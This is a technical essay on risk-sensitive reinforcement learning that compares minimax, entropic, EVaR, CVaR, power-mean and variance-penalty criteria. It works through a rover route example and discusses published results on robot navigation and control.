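The best-known test of Q̂-learning went badly. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) describes Chris Gaskett's 2003 test in a cliff world, a grid where an agent has to get from a start square to a goal without falling off a cliff, and where chance affects the outcome of its moves. When the agent always took the action that looked best, it learnt to jump off the cliff from the start square, which avoided the higher cost of taking a few steps and then falling anyway. When it sometimes took a random action instead, it found a path very close to the edge.

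The worst-case criterion recommends jumping if no policy can rule out a fall. Suppose each step costs 1, a fall ends the run at a cost of 100, the goal is several steps away, and the agent might slip over the edge at every step. Without discounting, jumping costs 100. Walking first and falling later costs at least 101, so jumping has the better worst case, even if the chance of a slip is one in a million. Discounting can reverse this by reducing the cost of later falls. One step followed by a fall costs 1 + 100γ, which is less than 100 whenever γ is below 0.99, so the agent then does better to delay the fall.

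The path along the edge is harder to explain. Q̂-learning converges to the same values however the agent picks its actions, as long as it keeps trying all of them. Probably the agent had not finished learning in at least one of the two cases, or several actions were tied. Either way, keeping further from the edge has no value under minimax if a fall remains possible, because minimax ignores how likely the fall is. Keeping further away makes the fall less likely but takes extra steps.

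Gaskett concluded, by Law's account, that this degree of pessimism suits games against an opponent and is inappropriate elsewhere. His softened version, β-pessimistic Q-learning, keeps a learning rate and moves each entry towards

$$c + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\min_{a'} Q(y,a') + \beta \max_{a'} Q(y,a')\Big]$$

in the form that García and Fernández print, rewritten here for costs. With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. Law and García and Fernández both say that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm, but the formula doesn't quite bear that out. The maximum in it runs over the agent's own next actions, while chance still enters as an average, so β = 1 gives the expected cost for an agent that always makes its own worst choice from the next step on. This kind of pessimism has some appeal in a cliff world. Beside the edge, the worst next action is to step off, so squares there look costly even if the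 agent never slips. With β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning but did reach the goal in some cases. Law does not say in how many.

### One chance in a million

The same weakness appears in the three-route example after a small change. Suppose every route also has a one-in-a-million chance of the full extra cost of 1,000, perhaps from an electrical fault, and that a run can have at most one mishap of any kind.

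| Route | Worst case before | Worst case after | Chance of the 1,000 loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,010 | 1,010 | about 1% |
| Ridge | 120 | 1,020 | 0.0001% |
| Detour | 30 | 1,030 | 0.0001% |

Minimax now picks Direct, the riskiest route, where the loss is about ten thousand times more likely than on Detour. The change adds only about 0.001 to each route's mean cost, but it reverses the minimax ranking. Every route now has the same possible loss, so the worst cases differ only by the ordinary cost of the drive, which is lowest on Direct.

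The choice therefore depends on which events the modeller has declared impossible. Few physical events have a probability of exactly zero, and a modeller who lists only a handful of outcomes has chosen to leave out the rest. About three million drives without a loss would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a loss is below one in a million, but no number of drives can show that it is zero. If wheel slip follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, there may be no finite worst case to compare.

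Minimax violates the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory. Suppose someone prefers a cost of 10 to a cost of 30, and a cost of 30 to a cost of 1,010. According to the axiom, they would accept a gamble between 10 and 1,010 rather than a certain 30 if the probability of 1,010 were small enough, though still above zero. Under minimax no such probability is small enough, because any gamble that could cost 1,010 counts as 1,010, which is worse than a certain 30.

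Minimax treats small losses the same way as terrible ones, for which refusing any risk for a small saving might be justified. It selects a certain cost of 30 over a gamble that costs 10 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of 31, and few rover operators would agree with that choice.

The Hurwicz criterion, which Law describes as a way to avoid extreme pessimism, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With a weight w on the worst, the original routes score 10 + 1,000w for Direct, 20 + 100w for Ridge and 30 for Detour. Direct has the lowest score and wins if w is below about 1.1%, Ridge wins from there to 10%, and Detour wins above 10%. But in the one-in-a-million variant, the scores are 10, 20 and 30, each plus 1,000w, so Direct wins at every weight. Putting less weight on the worst outcome doesn't help, because the score still doesn't depend on how likely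 that outcome is.

Another of Heger's proposals does help. As García and Fernández report it, this version of the worst case ignores the worst outcomes if their probability is below a chosen level α. With α at 0.1%, the rule ignores the electrical fault but still counts the 1% risks, so it picks Detour again. With α at 2%, it ignores every risk in the example and picks Direct. The designer has to choose α and needs at least rough probabilities to apply it, so the rule loses one of the main attractions of minimax.

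### When the guarantee is worth having

A considerable attraction of planning for the worst case is that it requires no probability estimates. Detour costs 30 whatever the chance of trouble on Direct, whereas changing that chance by a fraction of a percentage point can switch the expected-cost choice between Direct and Ridge. If the costs are in units of energy and the rover's battery holds 50, a worst case of 30 means the battery won't run out. The designer only has to list what can happen, and leaving out some improbable events may be easier to justify than assigning each a probability.

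Such a guarantee is most useful when the bad outcomes have a known limit and some policy avoids them. The original three routes meet both conditions. Gaskett's agent seems, from its behaviour, to have been in a world where no policy could rule out a fall, and the rover with the electrical fault is in a similar position. A designer can check for this by looking at the worst run of each serious candidate. If the same disaster appears in all of them, minimax can't do much to reduce the risk of it and will choose between them on minor differences in cost.

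Minimax looks better for walking robots. Morimoto and Atkeson used it to design a controller for a simulated two-legged robot with five links. The robot kept walking under unknown disturbances that made it fail with two other controllers, one designed by the same planning method without the minimax criterion and one tuned by hand. The minimax controller also used lower joint torques than the hand-tuned one, so robustness did not require more force in this comparison. The result comes from simulation, but minimax could be expected to do well on this kind of problem, because a controller designed to handle pushes can recover from them.

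Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case approach "typically too restrictive". That seems right for a rover on real ground, where every drive carries some remote chance of total loss. But "restrictive" doesn't quite describe the rule, since it can also send the rover down Direct.

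## How does an exponential penalty bridge the average and the worst case?

The entropic criterion lies between the mean and minimax. It applies an exponential function to the total cost C of each run, averages the results, and converts the average back into a cost:

$$\rho_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\log E\big[e^{\theta C}\big]$$

The logarithm is natural, and a larger θ means more risk aversion. The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure cost that has the same value under the criterion as the uncertain one. A cost that is always 30 has a certainty equivalent of 30 for every θ. An uncertain cost has a certainty equivalent above its mean. This is because the exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so bad runs raise the average more than good runs lower it.

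Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to MDPs, though they maximised the certainty equivalent of a reward. They used value iteration for processes of fixed length and policy iteration for processes that never end. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

For the three-route example the criterion gives these certainty equivalents:

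| θ | Direct | Ridge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (the mean) | 20 | 21 | 30 | Direct |
| 0.0001 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 30 | Direct |
| 0.001 | 27.0 | 21.1 | 30 | Ridge |
| 0.05 | 918 | 38.1 | 30 | Detour |
| very large (the worst case) | 1,010 | 120 | 30 | Detour |

As θ increases, the entropic criterion switches from Direct to Ridge at about 0.00019 and from Ridge to Detour at about 0.039. It selects Ridge across a two-hundredfold range of θ, although neither the mean nor minimax ever does.

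### The two limits

For small θ, the first terms of the exponential series give

$$E\big[e^{\theta C}\big] \approx 1 + \theta E[C] + \tfrac{\theta^2}{2}E[C^2]$$

Taking the logarithm with log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, dropping everything beyond θ², and dividing by θ leaves

$$\rho_\theta(C) \approx E[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

A slightly risk-averse planner adds roughly θ/2 times the variance to the expected cost. The variance is 9,900 for Direct and 99 for Ridge, so the approximation puts the first switch at about 0.0002, close to the true value. The approximation is poor for larger θ. At θ = 0.05 it gives Direct a value of 268 instead of 918, and it puts the second switch at 0.18 instead of 0.039. The variance treats unusually low and unusually high costs alike, whereas the later terms of the series reflect that all the surprises on these routes are bad ones.

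For large θ, let M be the worst possible cost and p its probability. The runs that cost M contribute p·exp(θM) to the average, so the average is at least that large. No run costs more than M, so the average is at most exp(θM). Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives

$$M + \frac{\log p}{\theta} \;\le\; \rho_\theta(C) \;\le\; M$$

Since log p is negative, the certainty equivalent is below the worst case by at most log(1/p)/θ, and this gap shrinks to zero as θ grows. Coraluppi and Marcus prove the same limit for MDPs with a fixed number of steps. They also argue that the criterion is a poor tool for trading off the mean against the worst case.

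When θ is large, the bound on the gap also changes little with the probability of the loss. The bound is 4.6/θ for a loss with probability 1% and 13.8/θ for a loss with probability one in a million, so making the loss ten thousand times less likely only triples the bound.

In the variant where an electrical fault gives every route a one-in-a-million chance of the full loss of 1,000, Detour's certainty equivalent at θ = 0.05 rises from 30 to about 754. Under this criterion, removing that one-in-a-million chance is therefore worth a certain cost of about 724. Ridge comes to about 744 and Direct to 918. Ridge now beats Detour because the 1% risk that used to count against it is negligible beside the fault, and its driving cost is lower. Detour no longer wins at any θ. Ridge wins up to about θ = 0.92, and above that the criterion picks Direct, as minimax does. An exponential penalty uses the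 probabilities, but at high enough θ it still fails in the same way as minimax.

### Utility and the costs already paid

The entropic criterion is a special case of expected-utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks gambles by the average of some function of the outcome, the utility function. Koenig and Simmons introduce the theory with the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁱ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss i. The expected payment is infinite, yet most people offer only about ten dollars for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people average the pleasure money gives them rather than the money. With a logarithmic utility function, someone who owns 1,000 dollars should pay at most 10.95 dollars for a ticket, and someone who owns 100 dollars should pay at most 7.79.

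For costs, minimising an average disutility is simpler. A risk-averse disutility curves upwards, and the entropic criterion uses exp(θC). Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ only converts the result back into units of cost, without changing the ranking.

The price of the lottery ticket depends on the buyer's wealth. In a sequential problem, the cost accumulated so far plays the role of wealth. This makes most utility functions awkward for planning, because the best action can change with that cost even when the state and the options are the same. Koenig and Simmons give an example in which the disutility is the square root of the total cost, which makes a robot mildly risk-seeking. The robot chooses between a sure cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already spent 0.10, the gamble is better, with an average disutility of 0.748 against 0.762. If it has spent 1.00,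 the sure cost is better, with 1.217 against 1.231.

*More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for general utility functions, adding the running total to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, though one with a much larger set of states.

With an exponential, the planner can forget the past. If it has already spent s and the remaining cost is C, then

$$E\big[e^{\theta(s+C)}\big] = e^{\theta s}\,E\big[e^{\theta C}\big]$$

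The factor exp(θs) is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. Adding s to every outcome of a gamble also adds s to its certainty equivalent. Koenig and Simmons, following Howard and Matheson, call this the delta property.

Only linear and exponential utility functions ensure that past costs never change a ranking. For a utility function u with this property and any past cost s, u(s + x) must rank gambles over the future cost x exactly as u(x) does. Two utility functions that agree on all gambles can differ only in scale and by a constant, so u(s + x) = a(s)u(x) + b(s). Differentiating with respect to x gives u′(s + x) = a(s)u′(x). The slope must therefore change by the same factor whenever x grows by s, wherever x starts, and only a constant or an exponential slope does that. Marthe and colleagues' theorem about which criteria a Bellman recursion can optimise identifies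 the same two families.

The recursion for undiscounted costs is

$$v(x) = \min_a \frac{1}{\theta}\log\sum_y p(x,a,y)\,e^{\theta[c(x,a,y)+v(y)]}$$

with v equal to zero at the goal. In the ball task without discounting, "grasp until it works" has a mean cost of 3.25. At θ = 1 its certainty equivalent is 3.56, still below the sure 4 for lining up the gripper first. The two are equal at θ = log 4, about 1.39, and above that the robot lines up first.

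Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, measured how much computation the entropic criterion saves by not tracking past costs. They designed a pump controller for two stormwater tanks to limit the overflow into sewers that also carry untreated wastewater. Planning with the entropic criterion took 10 minutes. Planning for conditional value at risk, which requires a record of the cost so far, used 491 times as many grid points and took 136 hours on the same 30-core set-up. They did little to optimise the code, so the ratio of running times is only a rough guide.

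### Reduction to ordinary planning

Writing w(x) for exp(θv(x)) removes the logarithm from the recursion:

$$w(x) = \min_a \sum_y p(x,a,y)\,e^{\theta c(x,a,y)}\,w(y)$$

The step costs are now part of the weights, and w equals 1 at the goal. Koenig and Simmons used this form to solve risk-sensitive problems with planners that do not account for risk.

The trick works most neatly for a risk-seeking agent (negative θ), which maximises w because dividing by a negative θ reverses the order. Every positive cost shrinks the weight of its transition, so the weights leaving a state add up to less than 1. Koenig and Simmons send the missing probability to an extra state with no way out. A plan's expected utility is then its probability of reaching the goal in the altered problem, so any planner that maximises that probability also maximises expected utility. In their blocks world, moving a block takes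 one minute and succeeds with probability 0.1. If every minute halves the utility, the probabilities of success and failure become 0.05 and 0.45, and the remaining 0.5 leads to the dead end.

Risk-seeking can make sense, for example in a robot competition where only first place matters. In one blocks-world task, a plan that paints blocks always takes six minutes. Three other plans rely on unreliable moves and average between 13 and 21 minutes, though two of them can finish in three minutes with luck. The six-minute plan is best for a risk-neutral robot and for every risk-averse one. A risk-seeking robot switches to one of those two plans only when θ is below about −0.93 per minute.

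For a risk-averse agent, the weights are larger than the probabilities and can add up to more than 1, so they can't be interpreted as probabilities. The same equations and most of the same algorithms apply, with one complication.

### When the criterion becomes infinite

Suppose a manoeuvre costs 1 per attempt, fails with probability q, and the rover repeats it until it works. The chance of needing exactly n attempts is qⁿ⁻¹(1 − q), so

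$$E\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = (1-q)\,e^{\theta}\,\big[1 + q e^{\theta} + (q e^{\theta})^2 + \dots\big]$$

Each additional failure multiplies the probability of a run by q and its penalty by exp(θ). The expected penalty is therefore finite only if q·exp(θ) < 1, or equivalently θ < −log q.

For q = 0.9 the limit on θ is 0.105. The mean cost is 10, and the certainty equivalent is 13.4 at θ = 0.05, 30 at θ = 0.1 and 55 at θ = 0.105. Just above the limit, the certainty equivalent is infinite. At θ = 0.11 it is infinite both for a manoeuvre that fails 90% of the time and for one that fails 95% of the time, so the criterion can't rank them, although the first is clearly better. In the blocks world, the certainty equivalents of all three plans that rely on the unreliable moves become infinite at the same limit of about 0.105 per minute. Minimax has the same problem with unlimited retries, but with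 the exponential penalty it appears at a moderate θ and with little warning.

The linear equation for w still has a solution when the true value is infinite, so software may not detect the problem. For q = 0.9 and θ = 0.2, that solution is −1.23. An average of exponentials can't be negative, but a program looking for the smallest w would select this value. Koenig and Simmons warn that planning methods can return plans whose true value is infinite as optimal. They suggest restricting the starting values or extending the algorithms to detect loops whose weights multiply to more than 1.

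Discounting keeps the criterion finite when step costs are bounded, but then the best action in a state can depend on the date.

### Total cost without discounting

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) studies undiscounted planning under the assumption that every stationary policy eventually ends the process. This assumption makes the mean finite, but not necessarily the entropic criterion. For a given policy, the certainty equivalent is finite exactly when the matrix of weights p·exp(θc) between unfinished states has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it determines whether repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks toward zero or grows without bound. In the retry example, the matrix is the single number q·exp(θ).

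If the best achievable certainty equivalent is finite, some stationary policy attains it, and the recursion has only one solution. The contraction argument for discounted costs doesn't apply directly, because a single update may widen the largest gap between two guesses. The proof instead uses a contraction that gives some states more weight than others. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) presents the conditions as both necessary and sufficient for the exponential update to be a contraction. Unlike earlier work, these results don't require all costs to have the same sign.

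They also limit the standard reduction that Hansen described, in which a discount factor γ stands for a chance 1 − γ of ending after every step. The reduction is correct for the mean, but a designer who uses discounting to model breakdowns removes uncertainty that a risk-averse criterion should respond to. For example, suppose a process costs 0.2 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted total is always exactly 2, so its certainty equivalent is 2 for every θ. If the process instead ends at random with probability 0.1 after each step, the total still averages 2 but varies, and its certainty equivalent rises with θ until it becomes infinite.

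Su and colleagues prefer a relative of the entropic criterion, the entropic value at risk (EVaR). For costs it is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{\theta>0}\Big[\rho_\theta(C) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big]$$

For any θ, the probability that C reaches a level t is at most E[exp(θC)]·exp(−θt). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for t gives the expression in brackets. EVaR is thus the lowest level t for which one of these bounds guarantees that the cost exceeds t with probability at most α. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α goes to 0. The designer chooses α, and the formula determines θ. The planner solves the entropic problem for a finite list of θ values and keeps the best policy, which can be as close to optimal as desired. This policy is again stationary.

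One test case is a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching 7, on going broke, or by choice. At α = 0.2 the gambler always quits immediately. At α = 0.4 the gambler bets 1 at a time and quits on falling to 1, so every game ends with 1 or 7. At α = 0.9 the bets are larger and some games end in ruin. A gambler who starts with 2 keeps 2 at α = 0.2, whereas the policy for α = 0.4 would end with an average of about 4.2.

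When a large loss is rare, EVaR can be far from conditional value at risk at the same α, although Su and colleagues list close approximation as one of its attractions. On Direct, the mean cost over the worst 10% of drives is 110, while the EVaR at α = 0.1 is about 650. In the three-route example, EVaR picks Detour for every α below about 0.87. The electrical fault alone raises Detour's EVaR at α = 0.1 from 30 to about 233.

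### Learning from samples

These methods need to know the transition probabilities. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement with a version of Q-learning. Rewritten for costs, the learner computes the surprise δ, which is the cost just incurred plus the best entry for the new state minus the current entry, and then updates

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \eta\,\big(e^{\theta\delta} - 1\big)$$

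where η is the learning rate. At θ = 0.05, a cost 100 above expectation raises the entry by 147η, while a cost 100 below expectation lowers it by only 0.99η. Unlike the entries in Heger's minimax algorithm, these can recover from a false alarm, though slowly. The learner also needs limits on δ. If a surprise falls outside them, the algorithm marks the value as infinite, and the paper concedes that good limits are hard to choose.

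On the gambling problem and on a cliff world, the EVaR estimates at α = 0.2 matched the exact solution after about 20,000 samples. In the cliff world, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.91, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 2. Across 48,000 simulated runs, the policy for α = 0.2 earned 1.92 on average and more than 0 in every run. The policy for α = 0.6, which should be less cautious, averaged −0.074.

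Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that both policies are optimal. For rewards, EVaR can't exceed the mean, so the second policy scores at most −0.074 by its own criterion. The first policy would almost certainly score well above zero by the same criterion. Either the reported numbers contain a mistake or the learner had not found the best policy for α = 0.6. The agreement with the exact solution at α = 0.2 is better evidence that the method works, at least in problems small enough for a table.

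Higher risk aversion also makes learning slower. The method in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) plans by simulating many possible futures. For the one-step version of the problem, with costs between −R and R, its error bound contains the factor exp(2θR) and shrinks at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. With R = 1,000, the same guarantee takes about 55 times as many simulations at θ = 0.001 as at θ close to zero. At θ = 0.05, the factor in the bound is e¹⁰⁰. The bound may be pessimistic, but simulations can miss rare accidents. A hundred simulated drives on Direct have a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimate is then 10 instead of 918.

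### Choosing θ

The parameter θ has units of one over cost, so a value that leads to cautious choices in one application may lead to reckless ones in another. When the costs of the three routes are in minutes, θ = 0.001 selects Ridge. Converting the costs to seconds without changing θ has the same effect as raising θ to 0.06, and the rover takes Detour. EVaR avoids this problem because α has no units.

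One way to choose θ is to ask the person responsible. Koenig and Simmons describe the usual method from utility theory, which is to find a gamble that the person considers equal to a sure outcome. With an exponential function, one answer determines θ. Suppose an operator would pay up to 2, twice the expected loss, to remove a 1% chance of losing 100. That gives θ ≈ 0.013. With the same θ, the operator would have to be willing to pay about 640 to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is 64 times the expected loss. If the operator finds the first answer reasonable and the second absurd, no θ can represent their preferences, because those preferences aren't exponential.

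θ is hard to choose because its useful range depends on the size of the loss. A loss L with a small probability p begins to dominate the average once exp(θL) reaches about 1/p, which happens near θ = log(1/p)/L. This threshold is about 0.046 for the trouble on Ridge and 0.0046 for the trouble on Direct. A rover that faces small and large losses on the same drive may therefore be nearly risk-neutral about the small ones and close to minimax about the large ones.

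Trying several values of θ is probably the most practical way to choose one, but it can mislead. Smith and Chapman simulated a thermostat that tries to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, with ten million runs for each setting. When the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C, more risk aversion reduced the variance of the cost and raised its mean, as the small-θ formula predicts. When it started at 20.5 °C or above, this tradeoff was trivial and held only for a narrow range of θ. Beyond that range, the mean and the variance both rose. The stormwater controller's results depended similarly on the starting water levels. A designer who tunes θ by its effect on the mean and variance should therefore test it from several starting states. A value that makes both worse is a sign that θ is too high for that purpose. Reading θ as an allowance for errors in the model leads to a different way of choosing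 it.

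## What do tail averages, power means, variance penalties and limits on failure choose instead?

At θ = 0.05, an electrical fault that happens once in a million drives raises Detour's entropic score from 30 to about 754. An operator who finds that excessive can choose among several other alternatives to the mean. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to an unlikely loss, and each leads to some odd choices of its own.

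### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For any α of at least 1%, the worst fraction α of drives on Direct contains every accident, and ordinary drives fill the rest. The accidents add 1,000 × 0.01/α to the average, so Direct scores 10 + 10/α. By the same reasoning, Ridge scores 20 + 1/α, and Detour always scores 30.

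| α | Direct | Ridge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 20 | 21 | 30 | Direct |
| 0.5 | 30 | 22 | 30 | Ridge |
| 0.05 | 210 | 40 | 30 | Detour |
| 0.01 | 1,010 | 120 | 30 | Detour |

Direct wins for α above 0.9, Ridge between 0.1 and 0.9, and Detour below 0.1.

The electrical fault barely affects CVaR. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 adds at most 0.001/α to any route's score, so at α = 0.05 Detour rises only to 30.02, and the two switching points stay where they were. Minimax wrongly favors Direct because every route has the same worst loss. CVaR does the same only when α falls to about one in a million.

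The definition needs some care when outcomes come in lumps. A common shorthand takes the mean of all costs at or above the quantile that marks the start of the tail. For Direct at α = 0.1 that quantile is 10, every drive costs at least 10, and the shorthand returns 20 instead of 110. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides, warns against this error and gives a formula that avoids it. For costs it reads

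$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big[\, z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big] \Big]$$

where z is a trial threshold. For Direct at α = 0.1 the best threshold is 10. The expected overrun above it is also 10, and dividing that by 0.1 adds 100.

CVaR is also coherent, meaning it meets four conditions. A plan that costs no more than another in every outcome never scores worse. Adding 10 to the cost of every outcome raises the score by 10. Doubling every cost doubles the score, so a change of units can't change the choice. And pooling two risky costs never gives a score above the sum of their separate scores.

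The mean, the worst case and EVaR are also coherent, according to Petrik, but the entropic criterion fails the doubling condition. Value at risk, the cost level that runs exceed with probability at most α, fails the pooling condition. At α = 1.5%, one drive on Direct has a value at risk of 10, because the chance of an accident is below 1.5%. Two independent drives have a 1.99% chance of at least one accident, so their combined value at risk is 1,020. Value at risk also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond that level are.

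CVaR is coherent, but it leaves out every cost outside the tail. At α = 0.1, a route that always costs 110 ties with Direct, although Direct costs 10 on 99 drives out of 100. CVaR is also risk-neutral inside the tail, so a 10% chance of an extra 100 on top of a usual cost of 10 scores 110, the same as a 1% chance of an extra 1,000. The usual answer to the first problem is to keep the mean as the objective and use CVaR only as a limit. The designer can address the second by lowering α, but that makes the first worse.

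### CVaR as a limit on learnt policies

*SteinGate* (2026) points out that a limit on mean cost lets many safe runs offset a few catastrophic ones. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) limit CVaR instead. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic learner steered a simulated robot past a hazardous area to a goal. Each step inside the area cost 1, a separate reward measured progress, and the CVaR limit was 15 for a run of up to 1,000 steps. The team trained each learner for three million steps from each of three random seeds, then ran the final policies 300 times.

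| Learner | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst 10% of runs | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The learner with a limit on mean cost stayed within it, but almost all of its cost came from a tenth of its runs, and its worst runs were far worse than those of the learner with no limit. With α = 0.1, even the worst tenth of runs had an average cost below 15, but the reward was the lowest of the five.

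Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with CVaR. Costs here can't be negative, so any policy with a mean cost of up to 13.5 meets the limit at α = 0.9, which makes that limit nearly the same as the one on the mean. Yet the learner with α = 0.9 had a mean cost of only 4.2 and still earned more reward than the learner with a limit on the mean, which suggests that the second learner had not found a good policy.

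Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic also assumes that future cost follows a bell curve. On Direct, this would overestimate CVaR for α = 0.1 (about 195 instead of 110) and underestimate it for α = 0.01 (about 285 instead of 1,010). The underestimate is the dangerous error because it makes Direct look safer than it is. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that the assumption can fail for costs with a heavy tail or several peaks.

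Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, estimated the quantiles of the cost instead of assuming a bell curve. Their learner had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks when compared with methods including Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. But their tables report mean costs, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, so they don't show whether the tail shrank. Keswani and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in CVaR that grows as 1/√α. If the quantiles are off by 1 (root mean square), CVaR can be off by 3.2 at α = 0.1 and by 10 at α = 0.01.

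Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. They used three navigation tasks, a cost budget of 25 per run and 100 test runs for each policy. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On a task that all five algorithms attempted, one kept within the budget with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

Targeting the tail didn't solve the problem on that task. As the penalties on cost grew, reward fell to almost nothing, while the cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. By contrast, on the two tasks with the worst tails among those where simulated robots had to walk or run below a speed limit, a learner with a CVaR penalty brought the tail within budget and kept its reward, but so did learners with a stricter limit on the mean. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether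 the robot can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, safe runs either earned little or were too rare. If that is right, a CVaR limit can help only where the learner can learn such policies, and a tighter limit on the mean may work just as well there.

Measuring CVaR takes many runs when α is small. *BCPPO* (2026) reports the mean over the worst 5% of 20 test runs, which is the single worst run. Twenty drives on Direct have an 82% chance of including no accident, in which case the estimated CVaR would be 10 instead of 210.

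### Power means

Szepesvári's own example of a criterion between the mean and the worst case raises each cost to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

$$M_p(C) = \big(E[C^p]\big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the worst case.

| p | Direct | Ridge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 30 | Direct |
| 2 | 101 | 23.2 | 30 | Ridge |
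| 3 | 218 | 29.3 | 30 | Ridge |
| 4 | 319 | 38.7 | 30 | Detour |

The switches come at about p = 1.03 and p = 3.08. Unlike θ, p has no units.

The power mean has a different weakness. Adding the same cost to every option can change the choice. Suppose unloading adds 25 to the cost of every route. At p = 4, Ridge now scores 54.0 and Detour 55, so the rover switches from Detour to Ridge. This happens because the extra cost makes the accident on Ridge smaller in proportion to the total.

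In the recursive version, it also matters when a cost occurs. A cost of 25 before the fork is already in the past when the rover chooses, so the rover still takes Detour. If the same cost comes after arrival, it is part of the future cost of every route, and the rover takes Ridge instead. An entropic planner without discounting would choose the same route in both cases.

Szepesvári requires all costs to be non-negative. Otherwise, with p = 2, a gain of 10 (a cost of −10) would count the same as a cost of 10. Adding a constant to every cost can remove the negative numbers, but a large constant pushes the ranking towards the one the mean would give, whatever p is. A power mean therefore makes most sense when zero has a natural meaning, as it does for energy used or time taken, and when the designer counts the same items in every comparison.

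The electrical fault matters more under power means than under CVaR. At p = 4, it raises Detour's score from 30 to 37.3, which is still the lowest. At p = 6, the fault dominates the scores, and Ridge beats Detour because Ridge's ordinary driving cost is lower. Direct beats Ridge only when p is above roughly 935, so the minimax mistake of choosing Direct is less of a practical worry.

### Variance penalties

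A variance penalty scores a plan by its mean cost plus k times the variance, E[C] + k Var(C). With k = 0 this is the mean. A very large k selects the plan with the least variance, however high its cost, so the criterion doesn't approach minimax as k grows.

On the three routes, the variance penalty looks sensible. Direct scores 20 + 9,900k, Ridge 21 + 99k and Detour 30. Direct has the lowest score when k is below about 0.0001, Ridge from there to 0.09, and Detour above that.

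A simpler example of the problem is the choice between a certain cost of 10 and a coin flip between costs of 0 and 10. The coin flip never costs more than 10 and costs nothing half the time. But its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so its score is 5 + 25k. When k is above 0.2, that score exceeds 10 and the criterion selects the certain cost, which violates the first condition of coherence. Petrik notes that, in general, variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones.

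In a sequential problem, the planner can act on this preference. Suppose a drive costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and afterwards the rover can waste 10 by idling. With k above 0.2, the best policy is to idle after a drive that costs 0, so that the total is always 10. The policy has to depend on what the drive cost, even if the rover ends up in the same place with the same options either way.

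Planning with variance is hard partly because it requires remembering past costs. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, finding the policy with the best mean under a limit on variance is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. They proved that some versions are strongly NP-hard, meaning they stay hard even if all the numbers are small. They also gave exact and approximate algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the numbers, which makes them most useful when costs are small whole numbers.

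They also showed that policies that use memory or randomness can do better than policies that use neither. The routes illustrate the benefit of randomness. With only Direct and Detour available and a variance limit of 1,000, Direct is too variable, so the rover must take Detour, at a cost of 30. If it instead takes Direct on a randomly chosen tenth of its drives, the variance is 999 and the mean cost falls to 29.

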